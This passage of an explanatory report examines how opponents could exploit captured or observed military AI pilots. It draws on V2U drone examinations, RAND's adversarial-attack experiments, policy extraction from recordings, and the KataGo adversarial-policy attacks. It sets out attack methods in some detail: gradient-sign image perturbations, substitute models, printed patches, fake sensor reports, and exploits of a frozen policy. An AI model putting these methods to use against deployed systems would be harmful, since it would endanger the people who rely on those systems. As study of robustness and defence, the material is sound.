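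The United States later obtained enough Soviet-designed aircraft to form a squadron. It set up the Constant Peg program in 1977, after heavy losses over North Vietnam exposed poor training in close combat, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Constant Peg*. The squadron, nicknamed the Red Eagles, flew MiG-17s, MiG-21s and later MiG-23s from a remote airfield in Nevada. *Red Eagles*, a memorial text in the Historical Marker Database, records more than 15,000 MiG flights between July 1979 and March 1988, with almost 6,000 aircrew taking part.

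Constant Peg let American pilots see how small a MiG looked at a distance and how quickly it turned, but other Americans flew the MiGs and could only imitate Soviet tactics. With a captured AI pilot, trainees could fight the same program they would face in combat, provided that the captor could get it running and the enemy hadn't since replaced it.

### Russia's V2U drones

Ukraine's examinations of Russian drones are the closest recent parallel, though a distant one. One of these drones, the V2U, is a small fixed-wing aircraft that carries up to three kilograms of explosive and attacks targets on the ground. It doesn't choose manoeuvres against enemy fighters, so examiners can't learn directly from its remains how an AI pilot fights. Their work does indicate what they can learn from a captured machine that carries an AI computer.

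*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), published by the Washington research organisation CSIS, is the main account in English. It draws heavily on Ukrainian military intelligence, which publishes a database of recovered parts, and on Ukrainian specialists who have examined the drones. Press articles about the V2U often rely on the same few examinations, so several articles may repeat a single finding. Ukraine also has reasons to publicise some findings and keep others secret. Another examiner could fairly easily check a claim that a drone contains a named commercial part, but most claims about how a drone makes decisions are much harder to check.

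Examiners found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact commercial computer suited to running neural networks, in the V2U, on a circuit board made by the Chinese company Leetop. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, but they had a laser altimeter, which measures height above the ground and helps a drone fly low without satellite navigation.

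The missing modem shows that nobody could have steered the later drones by radio in flight, and that jamming a control link would have been useless. It doesn't show whether the drones searched for targets themselves or followed a preset route to a preset point. As Bondar notes, finding the right components doesn't by itself confirm that a machine operated autonomously.

An examiner needs the software to learn more. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available neural network that finds objects in camera images, trained to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. Bondar adds that it works from contrast, shape and motion rather than by understanding what the objects are. This is slightly odd, because YOLOv5 normally assigns each object it finds to a category. The developers may have altered the network, or the description may combine evidence about several functions of the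 drone. An examiner might be able to settle the question by studying the trained network, but not from a list of components.

The claims about swarming rest mostly on observed behaviour. Observers have reported six or seven V2Us flying in formation at different heights, with distinctive markings on their wings. The drones may recognise one another by these markings, which would let them coordinate without radio, but Bondar says this is an inference. The markings are real, but they could also be there to help people tell the drones apart before launch, for example.

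In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar takes this to indicate that the drones selected their own targets and made decisions as a group. But drones recovered during the following two months still carried modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. Later V2Us had no modems, which makes them much better evidence of operation without a human controller.

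Hardware and flight behaviour have also cast doubt on claims about the autonomy of other Russian drones. Kronshtadt, which makes the large Orion drone, advertised growing autonomy, but examiners of recovered Orions found none of the advanced onboard computing that such functions would usually need. Reports said the Lancet attack drone had guided itself in its final approach to hit a fast-moving Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked more like a human operator's steering. The Orion evidence is stronger because a missing computer firmly limits what a drone can do, whereas judging from a flight path whether a human was steering involves the same guesswork as watching the Gripen from outside.

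CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the V2U "fully autonomous", yet also says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has only come closest. The label matters less to an opponent than which decisions the machine makes, what information it uses for each, and whether anyone can overrule it in flight.

### What a captured computer could contain

The most accessible material on a recovered computer may be its stored data, such as maps, the planned route, records of earlier flights, and lists of radar signals or target types. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground below with stored terrain data has to carry that data, which could show where its operators meant to send it. Flight records from an AI pilot could reveal more, because they might include the sensor readings from just before each decision, which an outside observer can't see.

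Analysts would next examine the program around the neural network, which converts raw sensor signals into the network's inputs and the network's outputs into control movements. It may also contain hand-written rules, such as a minimum height or a ban on firing without human approval. An analyst who found these rules could tell which limits came from the network and which from the surrounding software.

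The weights would be the most valuable find, and they could fit in a small file. A network with a million weights, at four bytes each, takes up four megabytes, about the size of a photograph. But an analyst can't use the weights without knowing how the layers connect and what each input means. If an input of 0.4 stands for distance, the analyst has to know whether that means 40 per cent of 100 kilometres or of 200. The surrounding program usually contains this information, so if the storage is partly damaged, an opponent could recover the weights but have no reliable way to use them.

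Commercial hardware makes a recovered program easier to run, because anyone with a program from a V2U could buy the same type of computer. Matching the hardware also avoids some of the small rounding differences that, in Lockheed Martin's tests of PHANG-MAN, sometimes turned a simulated win into a loss. If a network was adapted from a public model, the public version can serve as the starting point for a substitute. The substitute may still differ a lot from the target, because the developers' own training changes the weights.

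A working copy would mainly let an opponent run tests faster. HAVE DOUGHNUT's pilots made 102 flights in 40 flying days. If analysts copied a captured policy onto 100 computers, each able to simulate a five-minute fight in three seconds, they could run 10,000 fights in five minutes and repeat any of them with a single input changed. The fights would be only as realistic as the simulator, which would need a good model of the enemy's aircraft and sensors. The rest of the captured aircraft could help the analysts build that model. The next section describes an experiment in which researchers measured how much knowledge of a model's internals improves an attack.

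Even a perfectly preserved aircraft would lack the scoring rule, the training simulator and earlier versions of the policy, because developers have no need to load them onto it. The captor might therefore learn what the AI pilot does without learning why it does it.

Bondar cites analysis of recovered V2U software as evidence that Russia was developing further versions, including one for carrying supplies. Examiners could therefore read at least some of the software. An opponent of an AI pilot would want to go much further, by extracting the trained network and running it in a simulator.

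### Encryption, erasure and tamper protection

An owner can make the stored weights and program much harder to recover by encrypting them. This is more awkward on an aircraft than for an archived file, because the onboard computer has to decrypt the policy before it can fly the plane.

Whether a captor can decrypt the policy depends largely on where the owner keeps the key. If the key is built permanently into a chip, the aircraft can start up on its own, but anyone who captures the aircraft also gets the chip. If the ground crew loads the key before each flight into memory that is erased when the power fails, a wreck may contain only the encrypted file. An aircraft that lands intact with its power on would still hold both the key and the decrypted policy. Sending the key by radio would let the owner withhold it later, but the aircraft would need a working link, and a drone built like the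 later V2Us has none.

Erasure deals with some of these cases, and when it is automatic, it doesn't depend on a wingman being willing to shoot at a friendly aircraft. If the policy is encrypted, the aircraft can make it unreadable by deleting the only copy of the key, without wiping every file. It could do so on command, after a crash, or when it has been out of contact for too long. Each trigger can fail. A crash might cut the power before the computer reacts, and a false alarm might disable a healthy aircraft in the middle of a fight. An owner who sets the trigger cautiously to avoid false alarms accepts that some aircraft will be captured with the policy still readable.

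Anti-tamper design is meant to protect a computer after it has been captured. Engineers can make the computer erase its decryption key when a sensor detects that the case has been opened, refuse to run unapproved software, and keep the decrypted weights inside one protected chip. These measures add cost, and they complicate maintenance because the owner's mechanics also open cases and replace parts. They are easier to justify on an expensive combat aircraft than on a mass-produced drone. According to Bondar, the Russian Molniya attack drone initially cost about $300, and at that price even modest protection could be a large share of the total cost.

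If a captured computer still starts up, an analyst could feed it simulated sensor signals and record its responses, even if the policy's weights are encrypted. This is still black-box access, but it would provide far more data than a radar operator could gather by watching a few fights. With enough trials, the analyst could use the recordings to train a substitute model. The owner can prevent this by requiring a fresh key each time the computer starts, but then it can't restart in flight after a power failure unless the aircraft has a way to get a new key.

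### Physical limits and replaceable policies

Findings about an aircraft can stay useful for a long time. Japan couldn't quickly give thousands of Zeros better ailerons, so Sanders's advice still worked when Walsh used it more than six months after the first test flight. Findings about the MiG-21 lasted even longer. Redfa defected to Israel with one in 1966, and American crews were still training against the type in the 1980s. The Soviet Union almost certainly knew Israel had the aircraft, but it had no cheap way to change the design.

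Designers can still remove a physical weakness in a new version, and the makers of cheap drones can do it quickly. The V2Us with modems and those without are only about four months apart, so their builders changed the hardware about as quickly as some developers might retrain and test a policy.

An AI pilot's owner can also replace the policy on aircraft already in service, as long as the new version passes its tests and reaches the fleet. That could make a captured policy outdated within days. But if developers retrain with the same simulator, rewards and practice opponents, the new policy may repeat an old mistake, and an exploit developed on the captured copy may still work. Physical limits would also remain, because no update can make an airframe turn more tightly than its structure allows or let a forward-facing sensor see behind the aircraft.

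The owner also has to know that something needs fixing. According to Invention & Technology, there is no evidence that Japan ever learned of the Akutan Zero's recovery. After many losses, the owner of an AI pilot would be equally unsure whether the enemy had recovered the aircraft. An aircraft that disappears over enemy territory may have burned, sunk or landed almost intact in a field, and one without a data link can't send a final report. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that fully autonomous drones may leave few operator logs or video recordings of an engagement. The article makes this point about investigating unlawful attacks, but missing records would also make it harder for an owner to tell how it lost an aircraft and what the enemy recovered.

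The safest response is to treat every missing aircraft as compromised and update the rest. In a war with frequent losses, this could require almost continuous retraining and retesting, and a hurried update might introduce a worse fault than the one it removed. An owner might reasonably wait for signs that the enemy had learned something, such as several aircraft falling to the same unusual manoeuvre. An enemy that expected this would have a reason to save the manoeuvre until it could do a lot of damage.

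In 1943 the Americans moved the Akutan Zero to a wind-tunnel laboratory after dark and under cover to hide it from spies, but a few months later they put it on public display at Washington National Airport. By then Japan could learn little from the display that it could act on quickly. An air force that had extracted the current policy of an enemy's AI pilot would have to be more careful, because an enemy that found out could install a different policy.

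## What inside knowledge of a model is worth: RAND's experiment

An opponent that recovers an AI pilot's computer might get the weights, a few of the surrounding files, or nothing it can read. In the early 2020s, RAND, an American research organisation, measured how much such differences matter to an attacker. Its target was an image classifier, which gives each picture a single label and is much simpler than an AI pilot. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe the work in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*.

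### Five levels of knowledge

The classifier sorted tiny colour pictures into ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs, and labelled 73 per cent of them correctly. To attack it, the researchers changed every pixel slightly, in whichever direction made the model's error larger:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, and L a measure of the model's error. ∇L lists how fast L rises as each pixel value increases. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, and ε sets the size of the change. Calculating ∇L requires a model's weights, so an attacker without the target's weights has to use a substitute model's.

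| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Design and all the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Design and training data | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither design nor training data | 55 | 18% |

With ten equally common kinds of object, random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The attacker who knew nothing about the model therefore removed 55 of the 63 percentage points by which the model's accuracy exceeded random guessing. An attacker who already had the design and the training data gained only two more points by stealing the weights. The results for "training data only" and "design only" are too close to show which is worth more.

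The least-informed attacker did so well because it used a substitute network. Two networks trained to tell cars from ships will probably rely on similar edges, colours and shapes, so a change that makes one misclassify an image often does the same to the other. The attacker needs to know roughly which direction to change each pixel, and a rough copy can be enough for that. RAND's attacker guessed the network's design wrong but still got most of the directions right.

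The researchers wondered whether this was a quirk of their data, because the pictures they used are very alike, which could make separately trained models unusually similar. They therefore heavily blurred the pictures used to train the substitute, as if the attacker had used a different camera. The attack worked almost as well, with the target's accuracy at 20 per cent instead of 18. This was still a mild test, because the blurred pictures showed the same kinds of object as the originals. Someone imitating an AI pilot may have no examples of whole kinds of situation that the pilot trained on.

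Zhang and colleagues warn that the numbers could differ for other models and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the test on those it uses. They still advise keeping weights and training data secret, mainly because an attacker without them must spend more to build its own.

### Printed patches and simpler tricks

All five attacks altered the image inside the computer. An enemy on the battlefield usually has to change something the sensor will see, so RAND tested that too. The team drove a Jeep around high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They then ran the video through three detection programs, which find and name objects in a scene. The researchers had full knowledge of all three programs and designed colourful patches to cause detection errors.

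When the team added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patches were much less reliable. At about 100 feet they could cause a program to detect the Jeep as two objects, but the effect disappeared higher up because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The programs also made mistakes without patches, and one often labeled the Jeep a building.

A surveillance aircraft flies far higher than the drone did. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, which is too large to fit on a vehicle. Video also gives the defender many chances to identify a vehicle. If a patch worked in 99 per cent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated,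 but successive frames look much alike, so a real patch might work for a long stretch and then fail for another.

RAND concluded that attacks of this kind are hard to design and deliver, and that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. Its best evidence for the second point comes from testing a speaker-recognition program that was right 82 per cent of the time. A calculated disturbance too faint for a listener to notice reduced this to 70 per cent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the calculated attack was designed for transcription software, but the simpler methods needed no knowledge of the model.

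Simple tricks can also stop working once the program they target is retrained. In simulated radar images, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detection program's score from 57 to 32. After the team retrained the program on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56.

In the air, too, an enemy that can jam a fighter's radar or launch a convincing decoy may not need to understand the fighter's AI pilot. An intruder in the owner's network could do cruder damage, so would have little use for subtle changes to sensor data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, finds that ordinary cyber threats frequently outweigh the new ones that come with AI, and treats limiting access as the first line of defence.

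### Combining sensors

A painted pattern that confuses a camera does not change a radar echo. If a defender combines cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals, the attacker has to fool all of them at once, and RAND found no attack that could do this.

How the defender combines the sensors matters, though. Zhang and colleagues cite an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. A simple majority vote among the sensors might not have helped, because two of the three failed to identify her correctly. RAND recommends tracking every object continuously, even when its label changes.

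An AI pilot that compares radar with infrared would similarly be harder to fool with a decoy that looks real on only one of them. But combining sensors doesn't help against an enemy who exploits the policy with a real manoeuvre. The invented AI pilot that wasted its missiles on a retreating enemy measured the enemy's position correctly throughout, but still made a bad decision.

This is also why RAND's pessimism about delivering an attack applies only partly to air combat. Hiding a Jeep takes an enormous patch, but an enemy aircraft only has to fly a manoeuvre. However, the enemy can create only situations that a real aircraft can produce, whereas RAND's digital attacker could change any pixel.

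### Seeing inside an opponent

A classifier fails as soon as it mislabels a picture, but the error doesn't affect the next picture, whereas a policy's choices change what it sees next. The policy may recover from one bad turn, or the turn may lead to a situation that wasn't in its training, where it makes a worse one. An attacker also has to sustain the attack for many seconds against an opponent that keeps reacting. The attacker can't calculate the whole attack in one step, as RAND did with pixels, so it usually trains an adversarial policy by trial and error.

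In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested how much inside knowledge of a target helps an attacker. They trained 20 target programs to play a simulated football game, each controlling a team of 11, then froze them and trained attackers against each. One kind of attacker received only information about the pitch. Others also received information from inside the target's network at every step: the probabilities it gave to its next actions, its estimate of how well it was doing, or its activations (the numbers in the last layer before it chooses an action).

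Attackers that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as the ordinary attackers did after 50 million, and they finished with better scores. Inside knowledge therefore seems to have helped more here than in RAND's experiment, where it added at most ten points to an attack that already worked.

But the ordinary attackers also had 50 million steps of practice against the real target, which an air force would find very hard to get. If an AI pilot acts ten times a second, that is 58 days of continuous fighting. Nobody could arrange this with a live enemy aircraft, though a captured computer that still ran could provide it. For an opponent, a working copy to practise against is probably more useful than a view inside it. The tenfold saving would matter most if the owner changed the policy often and the opponent had only days to find a weakness.

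The football attackers could also still see inside the target's network during matches, whereas a fighter pilot couldn't see inside an enemy's computer in flight. The pilot's own aircraft could run a stolen copy of the enemy's AI during the fight, but it would have to estimate what the enemy's sensors were detecting, and the copy's predictions would be only as good as those estimates.

An attacker can also gain some of this advantage by predicting the target from its behaviour. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained an imitator on the target's moves and gave the attacker the imitator's predictions of the target's next move. In a simulated contest between a kicker and a goalkeeper, the attacker won 89 per cent of games, compared with 80 per cent for the best earlier method. In humanoid sumo wrestling it won about 72 per cent instead of 36, but it did no better in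 a third game, where one player tries to run past the other. The attackers won by moving in ways that the target handled badly, as an enemy pilot would want to, and did not touch its sensors. However, they practised against the real target throughout.

Casper and colleagues point out that the developer gains most from this kind of access, because it always has the weights and its enemies usually don't. An earlier version of the paper, *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that simulated running and hopping robots coped better, on average, with changes in mass and friction after training against attackers with access to their internals than after training without such attackers.

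### Copying a policy from recordings

An opponent without a captured computer would have to build its substitute from recordings. Researchers have studied this less than copying classifiers, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work on extracting reinforcement-learning policies as still limited. Several studies from 2026 show how much an opponent could learn from recordings.

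A small number of recordings may be enough to copy a single manoeuvre. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) used 30 simulator recordings of a Brazilian Air Force pilot climbing from low altitude, rolling and diving at a ground target. Its best network accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the pilot's commands when it had 16 measurements of the aircraft's state. This fell to 67 per cent with only the seven measurements that instruments report directly, which didn't include speeds or accelerations. A simpler network with no memory of earlier moments accounted for only 32 per cent. A foreign radar can measure speed quite well, but it can't record the pilot's stick and throttle movements, which the study had for every moment.

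A copy that accurately predicts an expert's choices may still fly badly. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone control, a copy chose the same type of movement as the expert in 98 per cent of recorded moments that it hadn't trained on. It then flew 60 missions and completed none, crashing in about half and running out of time in the rest. When the researchers swapped its inputs one at a time, changing the camera image or the destination had almost no effect on its commands, but changing its record of the previous command had a large effect. The copy failed because it had learned to repeat its previous command, since each command in the recordings was nearly the same as the one before.

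An analyst who tested such a copy only against old recordings would be badly misled. The copy would match the AI pilot almost perfectly until the opponent did something new, which is the situation the opponent cares about. Training an adversarial policy against a copy carries a related risk. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) notes, in experiments with the board game Connect Four, that a copied policy can memorise expert play and still be easy to beat once an opponent forces it into unfamiliar positions. The original may not share this weakness, so an opponent could spend months perfecting an exploit against a mistake that only its copy makes.

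A poor copy can still be good enough for some attacks. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated an attacker who reports vehicles that don't exist so that a learned traffic-light controller gives one road more green time. A copy trained on the view from that road alone predicted 79 per cent of the controller's choices, while one trained on the whole junction predicted 99 per cent. With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 5.3 seconds to 15.4 using the worse copy and 16.7 using the better one. Full access to the controller gave about 17 seconds, as did reporting as many vehicles as possible every time, which required no knowledge of the controller.

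Access to the weights made a big difference only when the researchers let the attacker alter all the controller's inputs, including ones that nobody at the roadside could reach. The wait then rose to 56 seconds. The realistic attacker could send only one useful kind of false input, and it was an obvious one. An enemy pilot has many more choices, such as when to turn, how fast to approach and whether to switch on the radar. Knowing the policy is therefore likely to be more useful in the air than at this junction.

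In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked simulated cars and drones, and a real wheeled robot on an indoor track. For each simulated target, they used 20 recorded runs to build a substitute and a model of how the machine would move, without sending the target any queries. They then made small changes to the target's inputs. This method drove the real robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while random changes of the same size never did. With access to the robot's own policy, the same method succeeded in 5 of 5 runs. A different method also succeeded in 5 of 5 with access, but in only 4 of 10 without it. The value of inside knowledge therefore depended a good deal on the attack method.

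An air force couldn't easily repeat this. The recordings contained what the policy sensed as well as what it did, and the attackers changed the robot's inputs inside its software. Flight records from a captured aircraft might supply the recordings, but a radar track would not. Changing an AI pilot's inputs would require breaking into the aircraft's systems or deceiving its sensors from outside, and RAND's patches show how much effectiveness an attack can lose at that step.

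### Replacing a stolen model

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence they call shelved models, which lets an owner respond to a theft. The owner divides its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and puts one into service. If an enemy steals that model, the owner replaces it with a spare. Attacks the enemy developed on the stolen model then have to work against the spare.

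The drawback of shelving models is that each one learns from less data. A single model trained on all the pictures kept 18 per cent accuracy against an attacker with no inside knowledge, and 8 per cent against one who had its weights. Three models, each trained on a third of the pictures, kept only 10 to 12 per cent against an attacker with no inside knowledge. An owner that shelved models would be two to four points better off after a theft, but six to eight points worse off without one. RAND advises shelving models only for owners who think a theft is likely.

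This drawback largely disappears for an AI pilot that learns in a simulator, because no fixed dataset has to be divided among the spares. Each spare can train in as many simulated fights as the first pilot, though the owner has to pay for the computing and test every spare before it flies.

It is less certain whether the spares would have different weaknesses. Saleh and colleagues trained five traffic controllers separately with the same method, and their attack worked on all of them. Fan and colleagues found that recordings of a different policy trained on the same task were about as useful to an attacker as recordings of the target itself. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, found that attacks on robot policies carried over between different training algorithms. But in all three studies the attacker altered the target's inputs. There is less evidence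 about exploits that consist only of the attacker's behaviour. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) leaves for future work whether an adversarial policy trained against one algorithm's agents would beat another algorithm's agents.

Bui and colleagues illustrate the best case for the owner with rock-paper-scissors. An attacker that trains against someone who always plays rock will learn to play paper every time, and will lose every round if the opponent changes to scissors. A spare protects the owner this way only if it fights differently, so the owner might train it with different rewards and practice opponents. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2020) describes a way to train a group of policies that each perform nearly as well as possible, but whose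 combined recordings are useless to anyone trying to copy them. This protects against observers but not thieves, who would get the policies themselves. An owner can check its spares in advance by training an adversarial policy against the one in service and testing in simulation whether it also beats the spares.

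## Training against a fixed opponent: the KataGo attacks

Most of the evidence on how well adversarial policies work comes from simulated sports and the board game Go. In both, researchers have beaten strong programs with tactics that look absurd.

### Winning by lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on simulated robots that had learned simple contests through self-play. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversarial policy won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

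To train this blocker, the researchers froze the runner's weights and then treated the runner as part of the simulated world, much like the floor. At each step,

next situation = T(s, a, b), where b comes from π(s)

Here s is the current situation, a the attacker's move, b the runner's move and π the runner's policy. T is the simulator's rules, which determine the next situation from the current one and both moves. Because π never changes, the attacker can treat the runner as part of a fixed environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for moves that win. If the runner kept learning too, a trick that worked early in training might fail later.

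The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It got no separate reward for blocking well. It could play the runner as often as it liked but couldn't see its weights. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the 680 million to 1.36 billion steps used to train the robots it attacked. The attacker's training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

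Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the runner lost because of what it saw. They replaced its view of the blocker's actual position with a fixed, typical one. The runner then beat the adversarial policy in 99 per cent of games, but its losses to the ordinary blocker rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Seeing the opponent normally helped the runner, but it also let the adversary make the runner fall. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games.

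The attack worked less well when the attacker had less freedom. In humanoid sumo wrestling, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary couldn't lie down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against two others, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspect this was because the attacker's joint positions made up only 15 of the numbers its victim received, compared with 24 for a humanoid. A distant fighter appears on radar as little more than a position, a speed and a direction, so by this reasoning it would have few ways to confuse an AI pilot through odd movements alone.

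Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. But a runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer deal with the ordinary blocker. When the researchers trained the runner against both opponents, the ordinary blocker won 57 per cent of games, up from 48. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the original had. Like the original, they lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner.

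### A blind spot in a superhuman program

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their mistakes might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo learned by self-play and is far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search looks ahead through continuations. The researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

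Wang and colleagues had what they call grey-box access to KataGo: they could run its network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Anyone can get this access because KataGo is free to download. To get the same access to an enemy's AI pilot, an air force would probably need a captured computer that still worked.

The attacker's network started with random weights and played against a frozen KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's would have taught it to play like KataGo. Most Go programs look ahead by assuming that the opponent chooses moves the same way they do. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers started with an early, weaker version of KataGo. As the attacker improved, they moved to later versions and then increased the amount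 of search KataGo used.

The attacker first won by making KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo controlled a large area but earned no points for it because a few of the attacker's stones were still inside. KataGo passed anyway, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search, and training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack worked much less well when KataGo searched even a little. The researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, which was about as strong as before against normal play.

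They then repeated the training against the protected program, and the new attacker found something more serious. It let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, surrounded the ring and captured it all at once. This cyclic attack also worked on KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
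| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of its games to the attacking program when it searched 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. An AI pilot that acts ten times a second has far less time to look ahead.

Training the cyclic attacker would take one data-centre graphics processor 2,223 days, or a hundred of them about three weeks. That is just under 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo isn't the only program with this kind of problem. Another team separately attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, an earlier Go program, and won 90 per cent of games when the copy played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits.

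For most of each game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. A developer who relied on an AI pilot's confidence estimates to detect problems might likewise get no warning until it was too late to act.

People, including professionals, had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. This is a reason to be cautious about a good record against ordinary opponents, such as Falco's 213 kills for 16 losses in the AlphaDogfight finals.

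### Who beat KataGo

The trained attacking program achieved the 97 per cent win rate, which some military writing wrongly credits to amateur players. The attacker played Go very badly, and the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Some researchers had expected such circles to mostly disappear among very strong players of games like Go.

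A person can also carry out the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other Go programs.

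The trained attacker did much worse against programs it hadn't practised on. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The attacker kept predicting the moves KataGo would make, and these programs often made different ones. Pelrine understood the general idea, so he could adjust, and he beat Leela Zero even when it searched 100,000 positions per move.

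An air force might therefore get more from an exploit that its pilots can understand than from one that only the original program can carry out. Analysts could let a computer find the weakness, study the recordings, and teach pilots a short rule like Sanders's advice to dive and then roll right. Pilots could adapt the rule if the enemy's AI behaved slightly differently from the copy. Nobody knows whether an AI pilot's weaknesses would be simple enough to teach this way. The robots' weakness probably wasn't simple enough, because it depended on the exact position of a body on the ground.

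### Attempts to fix it

From December 2022 KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 per cent more training, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version using 4,096 visits. It still captured rings of stones, but in a slightly different way.

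In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They trained new attacks against later versions of KataGo, a version they had repeatedly retrained themselves, and a Go program with a different kind of neural network.

| Defence | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New cyclic attack's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
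| More practice, including newer attacks, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the programs searched different amounts and the attackers trained for different lengths of time. But none of the defences made it rare for the new attacks to succeed.

The December 2023 version also had an unrelated weakness. An attacker could get KataGo to give up two stones as if it could then take one back. KataGo couldn't take it back, because a rule of Go forbids repeating an earlier position, and the exchange brought a doomed group of the attacker's stones back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule and had an input that marked the forbidden moves. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though it did worse than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searched more.

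Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the attacker it had just trained on, and it kept its resistance to the earlier ones. But this resistance didn't extend to new attackers, which varied the size and position of the ring, or the stones inside it, in ways a human would find almost as easy to counter as before. The last version beat all eight earlier attackers but lost 42 per cent of games to the ninth.

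A separate attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions used less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the last retrained version of KataGo. It won 81 per cent of games against that version at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The retraining had therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it had time to search, which would be less useful to an AI pilot that has to act at once.

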